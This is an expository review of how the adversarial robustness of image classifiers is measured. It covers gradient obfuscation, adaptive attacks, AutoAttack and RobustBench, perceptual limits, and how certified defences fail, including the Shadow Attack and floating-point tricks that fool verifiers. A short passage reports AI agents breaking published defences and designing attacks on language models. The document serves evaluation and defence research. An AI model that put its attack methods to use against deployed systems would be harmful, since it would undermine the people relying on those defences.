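- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the perturbation.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

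Thermometer encoding had shown the second sign in its developers' own results. A transfer attack reduced its accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the list doesn't cover every case, particularly among defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye's group had said much the same when they published the list. Researchers can therefore use the signs to identify a bad test, but a test can still be bad when none of them appear.

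### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, and the attacker may use everything known about it. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an attempt at one. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences to represent different ideas, and got past all of them using existing techniques. Most of the defences' developers had tried to adapt their attacks but had done it badly, often by reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence.

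One defence, for example, mixed each image with several others and averaged the network's answers. To test it, its developers computed several complete perturbations and averaged them, but an average of failed attacks is unlikely to succeed. Tramèr's group instead included the mixing in every step of the attack, which lowered robust accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the underlying network achieved without the defence.

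Another paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which can't be right. That budget lets an attacker turn every pixel of every image mid-grey, and when all the images are identical, no classifier can get more than 10% right on ten equally common classes. The developers had presented the same results as evidence that their defence was *not* obfuscating gradients. The error came from a series of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradient numerically unstable. When Tramèr's group removed the unstable operations and strengthened the attack, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

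The clearest case is k-Winners-Take-All, which was designed to make gradients useless to attackers. Each layer of the network passes on only its k largest values, in this case the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. If the cutoff falls between values of 0.501 and 0.500, a very small change to the image can reverse their order, and the next layer then receives quite different numbers. As the image changes, the loss stays roughly level for a tiny distance, jumps, and levels out again. The gradient describes only the level stretch where the image lies.

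The developers attacked an adversarially trained version of the defence with 20 to 40 gradient steps and with transfer attacks, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Tramèr's group began with 400 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the loss near some of the images and saw jumps in it.

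At each step of the attack, Tramèr's group estimated the average slope of the loss from 20,000 random perturbations with a typical size of 8/255. Averaging can reveal a direction that the slope at a single point misses, just as comparing heights at two places on a staircase shows which way is up, even though the staircase is flat at almost every point. After 100 attack steps, robust accuracy was 0.16%.

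Adversarial training normally leaves a CIFAR-10 network with over 40% accuracy at this budget, so adding k-Winners-Take-All left the network far less robust than adversarial training alone would have. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training had been following useless gradients.

No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. This is a problem because few developers have the skill or the incentive to spend weeks breaking their own work.

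### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a partial solution. Their AutoAttack has no settings to choose, so a developer can't weaken it by choosing badly. It runs four attacks:

- **APGD with cross-entropy loss** is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.
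- **APGD with a second loss** aims at nine different wrong labels in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box method that makes random changes and uses no gradients.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy can fail on a very confident network. Suppose that a network gives its three leading labels scores of 10, 8 and 5, and that the first is correct. The correct label then has a probability of about 88%, and the gradient is useful. Multiply all the scores by 100, and the network makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability of the second label drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷. A computer working at ordinary precision rounds that to zero, and the gradient disappears. Croce and Hein's alternative, the *difference of logits ratio*, is

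DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the correct label and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, and it is still −0.4 after the multiplication.

One defence typically gave its chosen label a score near 0 and all the others scores near −200. When Croce and Hein tested a network with this defence, it had 89.48% robust accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy loss and 0.00% against APGD with a different loss. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, so one ineffective attack does little harm as long as another works.

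Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with AutoAttack. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points. The ranking of the models also changed. On CIFAR-10, the reported robust accuracy was 68.7% for adversarial interpolation training and 47.0% for the network by Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, adversarial interpolation training scored 36.5% and Mądry's network scored 44.0%.

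*RobustBench* was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench*. Its standard test is AutoAttack, but its leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found with another attack, and ranks models by that figure. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 44.04% for Mądry's network. Both models were adversarially trained, but the leading one used 300 million additional synthetic images. Both figures come from the same test, so most of the improvement is probably real.

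Only four of the 98 defended networks on the list score more than one point lower under another attack than under AutoAttack. One is a k-Winners-Take-All network. The other three each add a component to a network that is also on the list:

| Added component | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
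| MeanSparse, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seemed to help under AutoAttack, but a better attack then reduced the score to below that of the original network. The better attack was APGD with BPDA for MeanSparse, and a transfer attack computed on the original network for the Neural ODE block. Without these results, MeanSparse would top the leaderboard.

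The other 94 scores are harder to interpret. AutoAttack may have come close to the true value, or nobody may have tried very hard to beat it. Some stronger general attacks exist. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues on an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

AutoAttack can warn of some failures. It prints a message if Square Attack lowers the accuracy left after the white-box attacks by more than 0.2 percentage points, since a black-box attack shouldn't find much that they missed. This rule was added because of the k-Winners-Take-All network on the leaderboard. AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to 18.50%, mostly through Square Attack, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced it to 7.40%.

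### Defences that the leaderboard excludes

*RobustBench* excludes three kinds of defence: networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that use randomness, and networks that run an optimisation for each input at test time. All three can make standard attacks fail without making the network more robust, and nobody has found one test that works reliably for all of them.

Croce and Hein tried a version of AutoAttack on nine randomised models, averaging 20 gradients at each step. Accuracy was lower than reported for all nine, and by more than 10 points for seven. But averaging isn't always enough. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr's group studied was a detector that tested for unusual responses to random noise. Its developers had averaged over the noise in their own attack with little success, because the attack still made the network abnormally confident in the wrong label,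 which the detector flagged. Tramèr's group instead tried to match the network's scores for an ordinary image from another class, and the detector then caught none of the attacks.

The most prominent defence outside the leaderboard's rules is *diffusion purification*. It adds random noise to an image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and classifies the result, in the hope that the perturbation is removed along with the noise. Purification is random and takes many steps, so it has two of the three problems that Athalye and colleagues described. PixelDefend, which used a similar idea, had already failed.

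Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that the robustness of diffusion purification collapses under a proper test, according to Talluri. Earlier tests had computed the gradient through the diffusion steps incorrectly and purified each image too few times. The group that developed the DiffHammer testing framework independently confirmed the result.

The number of purifications matters because the same image can receive a different label each time. Suppose an adversarial example causes an error in 30% of purifications. A test that purifies it once will usually count it as a failed attack. An attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one error.

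Taking a majority vote over several purifications reduces errors only while each purification is wrong less than half the time. At an error rate of 30%, a vote over 11 purifications is wrong about 8% of the time. If a better attack raises the error rate to 60%, the vote is wrong about 75% of the time. Kassis and colleagues found that versions with a majority vote collapsed too.

### The same attack, differently programmed

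A developer who chooses the right attack may still use a poor implementation of it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks and gave each attack the same number of computations. For every perturbation size, AttackBench records the lowest accuracy to which any attack reduced the network. An attack's *optimality* measures how closely it matches this best result across all sizes, with 100% for a perfect match.

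On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack had an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib software library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A reported robustness "against APGD" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also names the software and settings. Even an optimality of 100% would mean only that no other attack in the comparison did better.

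Watching an attack as it runs may not help a developer recognise a poor test. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Their losses rose similarly during an attack, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 was 8.35% and 68.24% respectively. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably show how robust a network is.

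The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the loss curves came from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks were about equally robust (73.0% and 75.3%) and should have similar curves. The results are better evidence that a score at one budget is a poor predictor of the score at another.

Durgule also measured how similar the gradient's direction was from one step to the next, where 1 means the same direction. At the first step, the average similarity was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Durgule takes this as a sign that a robust network doesn't need steady gradients. But unsteady gradients can also make PGD fail, as they did for k-Winners-Take-All. The study used only PGD, with 20 steps and three restarts, so AutoAttack might have lowered the 68.24%.

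### Can AI agents break defences?

Testing a defence properly takes expert time, and often nobody can run the code. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found 211 sufficiently different defence papers with public code, but could get the defences from only 46 to work. The failures were mostly due to outdated or poorly documented software. The scores in the other papers are very difficult for anyone else to check.

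Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark of 51 defences from those 46 papers, some of them different versions of the same idea, and added 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. An AI agent receives the paper and the code and has to produce adversarial examples that defeat the defence. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the course defences. Including a published attack on the defence in the agent's instructions didn't help significantly, which suggests that the agents struggled more with carrying out an attack on messy research code than with finding the idea. Carlini and colleagues warn that a success in the benchmark isn't conclusive evidence against a defence, because some of the versions they tested may be simplified or poorly tuned.

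These scores date from early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. *Claudini (2026)* reports that AI agents designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 published ones, although the targets were language models, not image classifiers. The paper recommends this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had concluded six years earlier that adaptive attacks couldn't be automated. The agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning existing attacks, but existing tools had also been enough for Tramèr's group to break all thirteen defences.

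## Do benchmarks test the changes that people would overlook?

Even an attack that always found the worst perturbation within the budget would not test changes outside it. The standard CIFAR-10 test allows any change of up to 8/255 per value. The budget is a substitute for human judgement, but it excludes some large changes that people overlook and allows some changes that alter what people see.

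Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) separated the two problems in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. A limit on the size of a change is *necessary* for similarity if every image that looks like the original lies within it, and *sufficient* if every image within it looks like the original.

The shifted fence described earlier shows that a change can exceed the usual limits and still be overlooked. Sharif's group give two examples from CIFAR-10 in which a slight rotation or shift changed nearly every pixel value. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that networks hardened against ℓ∞ perturbations remain vulnerable to small movements like these.

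### How well norms match human judgement

To test whether the limits are sufficient, Sharif's group showed 399 people small images and asked them to choose one of ten labels for each. Some participants saw unaltered images, and others saw images altered to fool only a network. A third group saw images that were about as close to the originals but were designed to mislead people too. For the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, a team member made these images by hand in a photo editor. For the other norms, a program steered the attack towards images with low structural similarity (SSIM) to the original.

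| Limit | Unaltered images | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% correct | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, distance of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The same distance can therefore leave an image recognisable or make it look like something else. But on CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ limit was three times the usual budget, and the ℓ2 limit was more than three times the largest ℓ2 norm possible within that budget. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might not fool people, so their study doesn't settle whether staying within the usual budget keeps an image recognisable.

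In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied much smaller changes. Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation until they could just see a difference. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check.

The design made it possible to test all the norms at once. If a perturbation changes s values by a levels each, its ℓp norm is

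a · s^(1/p)

Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have the same ℓp norm for every p. If an ℓp norm exactly matched human vision, people would start to notice both at the same size of change. In the cat photograph, one perturbation changed 288 red values scattered at random, and people noticed it at a median of 62 levels. Another changed 288 red values around the cat's eyes, and people noticed it at 37, so no ℓp norm exactly describes what people notice.

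The size of the changed area also mattered. People noticed changes to a small rectangle of the cat picture at 35 levels and to a much larger square at 12, though the ℓ∞ norm treats equal changes as equal wherever they are. The rarely used ℓ3 norm came closest to human judgements, but it still varied considerably. The study used only three photographs and mostly artificial patterns such as dots and squares, so it is weak evidence for recommending ℓ3. It is stronger evidence that norms don't match human judgements exactly, since one clear counterexample is enough to show this.

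Sen's group also surveyed 32 attack papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of those used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

### When a model is too robust

If the budget allows a change of meaning, a robustness test can reward a wrong answer. Suppose that someone alters a handwritten 3 until people read it as a 5, and the change fits within the budget. A model that still answers "3" passes the test. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study such images, known as *invariance adversarial examples*. If f is the model and O(x) is the label that people give to x, an invariance example x* meets three conditions:

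- f(x*) = f(x), so the model keeps its answer.
- O(x*) ≠ O(x), so people change theirs to another valid label.
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change is within the budget.

Choosing a better ε doesn't generally solve the problem. Suppose the nearest image that people would label differently from the original is at distance 3, and a harmless variation of the original is at distance 5. A model that is robust only up to 2 may fail on the harmless variation, but one that is robust up to 5 must give the image at distance 3 the original's label, which is wrong.

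A distance measure would avoid this only if it placed every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. With such a measure, one could build a perfect classifier by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Constructing the measure is therefore as hard as the classification task.

To make invariance examples, Tramèr and colleagues searched for the closest image of a different digit to each MNIST digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the automatic attack succeeded on 21% of digits and the manual one on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

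Robust models did worse on these images than an ordinary network. On the successful examples at a perturbation budget of 0.3, the ordinary network's label matched people's new label 33% of the time, compared with 0% for a network adversarially trained at that budget.

The attack also exposed a weakness in a certified defence that guaranteed the original answer on at least 87% of test digits for any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, its label matched theirs 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. The certificate was still mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the wrong answer for many of these images.

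Ordinary test digits don't reveal the problem because they are centred and clean. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, and a change of 0.4 doesn't destroy that clue. A model can score well by relying on this clue, without using the digit's shape as people do. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the models closer to human judgement, but they still did worse than the undefended network.

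A budget of 0.4 is extreme, but training at a budget of only 0.1 made networks more vulnerable to invariance examples than an undefended network. Tramèr's group expected the same trade-off on photographs once models could resist larger perturbations. They cited work by Co and colleagues in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a patterned shower curtain.

### How far can CIFAR-10 scores rise?

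Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found evidence of the problem at the standard budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they asked why the best CIFAR-10 models had only about 71% robust accuracy, even though ordinary models classify nearly all clean images correctly. One possible reason was that the models were too small or were trained on too little data.

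To test this, they adversarially trained WideResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula that predicts the loss, L, from the number of parameters, N, and training images, D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but E stays constant. For synthetic images as good as real ones, α was 0.24, β was 0.23 and E was 0.48. With exponents this small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

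A second fit converts loss into robust accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The paper's predicted ceiling, with an unlimited model and unlimited perfect data, is about 90% accuracy, where L is 0.48. That ceiling depends on the assumptions. With one of the better image generators in the study, E is about 0.56 and the ceiling is about 84%. A different formula fitted to the same kind of data gives an E of 0.52 for perfect images and a ceiling of about 87%. The predictions also extend far beyond the experiments. Bartoldson's group estimate that reaching human performance would take 10³⁰ computing operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, while their largest training run used about 10²¹ operations.

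The scaling laws were more immediately useful for choosing a model's size. They suggested that the previous best network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, while the earlier network scored 70.69%. The team's largest network, with 366 million parameters, scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

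That score has hardly been beaten. The model that achieved it led RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first in June. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher score of 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% on clean images. They used a network based on self-attention and a very long training run, but their model was not on the April leaderboard.

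### Are the model's mistakes really mistakes?

AutoAttack made the model with 73.71% robust accuracy misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 tried to label the altered versions of these images and marked their confidence as low or high. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. The people did about 25% better on the unaltered versions.

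The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one judge did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 (27.7%) were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the judges chose the same wrong label as the network. In one case, the benchmark still labelled the image a horse, but the judges no longer saw one. The other 61% did not show the labelled object clearly.

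Removing the invalid images raises the model's accuracy to

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) ≈ 79.5%

The result depends on how strictly the judges define validity. If they had judged a hypothetical 40% of the 2,629 images invalid, accuracy on the rest would have been 82.4%.

This correction removes whole photographs, although the judges saw only one perturbation of each. A different perturbation of the same photograph might also fool the model while leaving the object recognisable. The model's robust accuracy is still 73.71% if such a perturbation exists for all 727 photographs, and 80.98% if none exists. Only a new attack restricted to valid images could narrow that range, and a stronger attack might also find errors that AutoAttack missed.

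Nobody checked the 7,371 photographs on which the attack failed. Some might have invariance examples within the budget, where people would see a different object but the model would keep its old answer. The benchmark would count those as successes for the model. Some of the 727 images may also have been hard to recognise from the start, since people mislabelled more than a tenth of the full 2,629 in their unaltered versions. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three colleagues and a language model are a small panel.

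If people could label all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks. Bartoldson's group take this as support for the ceiling, but the agreement may be partly a coincidence. The ceiling depends on the formula used to predict it, and the human figure is for images computed to fool one network. Attacking a different network would produce different images, and an attack designed to fool people could lower their accuracy.

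So the correction can't simply be applied to the rest of the leaderboard. Bartoldson's group cites work by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that perturbations from a robust network fool people more easily. If so, a benchmark that doesn't account for validity may underrate the most robust models more than the others.

### Other ways to set the limit

One alternative is to measure the distance between two images by the features a neural network extracts from them instead of by their pixels. In 2021, Laidlaw and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers on perturbations limited by one such measure, LPIPS. The classifiers also resisted types of attack they had not trained on, including recolouring and small spatial distortions.

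However, distances between network features don't always match human perception. Sen's group tested the last hidden layer of Inception v3 on the macaw photograph. The distance at which people could just notice a change was typically 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a PGD perturbation. A limit of 5 would therefore exclude a PGD perturbation that people could barely notice, but allow dots well past the point where people noticed them. LPIPS uses several layers and may do better, but it also agreed poorly with the human ratings in the *SCOOTER* study.

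SSIM has similar problems. Sharif and colleagues give an example in which two pictures of different animals have an SSIM of 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it have an SSIM of only 0.77. Combining measures doesn't necessarily help. Requiring an image to satisfy both an ℓp limit and an SSIM limit still excludes harmless shifts, and accepting an image that satisfies either one still lets in images that look different.

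Another option is to test several types of attack and count an image as robust only if the model withstands them all, since an attacker can choose the type. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* argues that any single type that is simple to define is probably insufficient. Talluri tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes. These limits cover more perturbations but still leave out most recolouring and movement. They also include ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.3, three times the size at which Sharif's participants misread most of the images designed to mislead them, so we may learn little about a model from its failures at that size.

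People could also check the attacked images directly, as Bartoldson's group did, but this is slow. Each of their three human judges labelled 5,258 images, including the clean versions. People would also have to check a new set of attacked images for each model, because AutoAttack computes new perturbations each time. Sharif's group recommends using both automatic measures and human studies until someone finds a better measure.

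### What are these tests for?

Gilmer and colleagues objected to the purpose of ℓp tests in 2018, arguing that real attackers seldom need an imperceptible change. A defence against tiny perturbations does not stop the person streaming a boxing match from cropping the picture, or someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign from knocking the sign over.

*An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, an essay on the blog Modern Descartes, calls the focus on norms "a kind of streetlight error", like looking for lost keys only where there is light. It adds that most defences make more mistakes on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who tries unaltered images until one fails. This loss of accuracy has shrunk. On the April 2026 RobustBench list, an undefended WideResNet misclassified 5.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 12.9% for the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues and 6.3%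 for the 73.71% model. But the best undefended networks make almost no errors on these images, so robust networks are still less accurate on them.

The case for norms is even weaker when nobody looks at the input. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) notes that norms then limit the attacker more or less arbitrarily. For network traffic, the paper instead keeps features such as the packet rate within the range observed for each class of traffic, so that the altered traffic still behaves plausibly.

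Defenders of ℓp tests can accept most of this and still treat the tests as a minimum requirement. A model that fails after a tiny change to each pixel is unlikely to cope with an attacker who has more freedom. *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness* (2022) makes this argument, saying that poor results under these norms make failure in real use much more likely. Norms are also easy to compute, so researchers can compare models without recruiting people to judge every image.

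Another reason, given by Goodfellow (2018) in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, is that researchers need a rule for deciding which altered images should keep their original label, and some norms provide a better rule than others. In his MNIST example, under the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, a digit is closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself. He notes that most work uses ℓ∞.

A minimum requirement is only fair if every change within the budget preserves the correct label. At 8/255, some allowed changes may alter the correct label for hundreds of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. A good model therefore doesn't need to score 100%, and one that did might be too robust, keeping its original label even when the correct one has changed. Passing the test is also weak evidence of robustness to larger changes, such as the colour shifts that caused the network by Mądry and colleagues to misclassify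 images.

However, most of the failures were on valid images. Of the 2,629 images that the 73.71% model got wrong, 1,902 still showed the right object clearly enough for the judges to count them as valid.

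## Do proofs and audits of robustness give a more reliable measure?

When an attack fails on an image, a better one might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that the model gives the same output for every input within a radius r of a particular input x, so no attack within that radius can change the output. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

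Even within that radius, a certificate doesn't show that the label is correct. Researchers can exclude certificates for wrong answers when they calculate certified accuracy because they know the correct labels, which aren't available when a system is in use.

One way to obtain a certificate is to limit how fast the model's scores can change. The maximum rate of change is called the *Lipschitz constant*. If the leading label is 3 points ahead and its lead can shrink by at most 2 points per unit of ℓ2 distance, no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can change the label. Another method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates the lowest and highest value that each activation could take under an ℓ∞ budget, one layer at a time. Both methods overestimate what a perturbation can do, so they sometimes fail to certify an image that is robust.

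### Certifying with random noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a method that works with any classifier f. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The robustness certificate applies to this vote, not to f itself.

A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote can't change much. To find out how much, suppose that there are two labels and that f gives label A to a share pA of the copies. Of all the classifiers with that share, the one that loses the most votes when an attacker adds δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In this worst case, A's share falls to

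Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Label A keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which means that ‖δ‖₂ must be less than σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). With more labels, and a share pB for the runner-up, the certified radius is

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone, though a real network may be robust beyond it.

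Nobody can calculate the shares exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower limit for pA from a sample. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 10,000 copies all receive the same label, the lower limit for pA is about 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2σ, or 1.6 in this example.

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier had 67% clean accuracy with σ = 0.25, and they certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and they certified 12% of images at a radius of 3.

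A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Making every value one grey level brighter gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.5, which is already outside it. Now suppose that a red car fills a tenth of the picture and someone recolours it green, lowering the red value by 0.7 and raising the green value by 0.7 in about 5,000 pixels. The norm is then

0.7 × √10,035 ≈ 70

which is 60 times the certified radius.

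### A wrong label with a genuine certificate

An attacker who goes outside the radius can also obtain a certificate for the altered image. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this with the Shadow Attack, which looks for a perturbation δ that maximises

L(x + δ) − λ_c · C(δ) − λ_tv · TV(δ) − λ_s · Dissim(δ)

The first term rewards a confident wrong answer. Against randomised smoothing, the attack averages this term over hundreds of noisy copies of the image, so that most of them receive the same wrong label. The other terms keep the change natural-looking. C penalises large average changes in each colour channel, TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and Dissim penalises different changes to red, green and blue. The attack mostly lightens and darkens the image smoothly, and it sets no limit on the ℓp norm of the change.

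On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered, misclassified images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for unaltered images. The altered images also had larger radii at the three other noise levels. The ImageNet results were weaker, perhaps because the attack tried only ten wrong labels per image. There, the altered images had about the same radii as unaltered images at the lowest noise level and smaller radii at the other two, for instance 0.38 against 0.61.

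Ghiasi's group also attacked CROWN-IBP, a form of interval bound propagation, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. CROWN-IBP certified wrong labels for about 33% of the attacked images, but correct labels for only 28–29% of unaltered images. The group showed examples of the altered images but did not report testing them on viewers.

The theorem still holds. The certificate for the altered image, x′, correctly guarantees that every image within a given radius of x′ receives the same label as x′. The original is outside that radius because the attack moved too far from it. A certificate therefore isn't a reliable sign that an input is unaltered, since a differently labelled original would prevent certification only if the attacker had stayed within the radius. A system that accepts certified inputs automatically and sends the rest to a person would let many Shadow Attack images through.

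### When the proof itself is wrong

Exact verifiers, unlike the methods above, are supposed to decide every case, either by proving that an image is robust or by producing a counterexample. Most of them assume the network calculates with perfect precision, but computers round numbers. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁷, so 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ gives 0, while 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 gives 1.

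Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to disprove robustness results from the verifier MIPVerify. They darkened an image until the verifier only just declared it robust, found the image within the perturbation budget that was closest to being misclassified, and made tiny random changes to that image until rounding changed the network's answer. The attack worked in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 64 images and five ways of running the network. For CIFAR-10, it worked on between 6 and 25 of the 32 images, depending on which software routine did the calculations.

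A small safety margin might rule out those images, which were chosen to lie at the very edge of what the verifier would accept, but it doesn't solve the problem if the attacker designed the network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a switch from sums like the one above and added it to a digit classifier. Slightly brightening the top left pixel made the classifier change its answer to the next digit. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of test digits were vulnerable, the same as without the switch, but the correct figure was 100%.

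As a defence, Zombori's group randomly changed every weight by up to one part in a billion. This either disabled the switch or let the verifier detect it, in one test on 98.3% of the digits. They expect other numerical attacks to need other defences.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier whose calculations are exact and whose code is formally verified. On three ordinary networks, its certificates failed only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. Murray then changed the weights so that each network added a huge number to its internal values and later subtracted it. At the standard radii, this produced false certificates for 0.25% of the certified MNIST images and 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images, with little loss of accuracy. Rounding in the network's arithmetic is therefore a serious concern mainly for people who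 received the network from someone they don't know.

Simple certificates can be made sound against rounding errors with little computation. Murray's own certifier calculates how far rounding could move the scores and requires the top label to lead by that much more. It takes milliseconds per image, but it handles only fully connected networks. It loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measurements on the network before deployment recovered most of the loss. ERAN, an older tool that also allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks at 32-bit precision.

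The drawbacks are greater for exact verifiers. According to Jia and Rinard, a solver that used exact fractions would probably be too slow, and its proofs would apply only to a network that also ran in exact arithmetic. Cautious rounding is more practical, but a proof that relies on it may no longer hold if the network runs on different hardware or with a faster algorithm.

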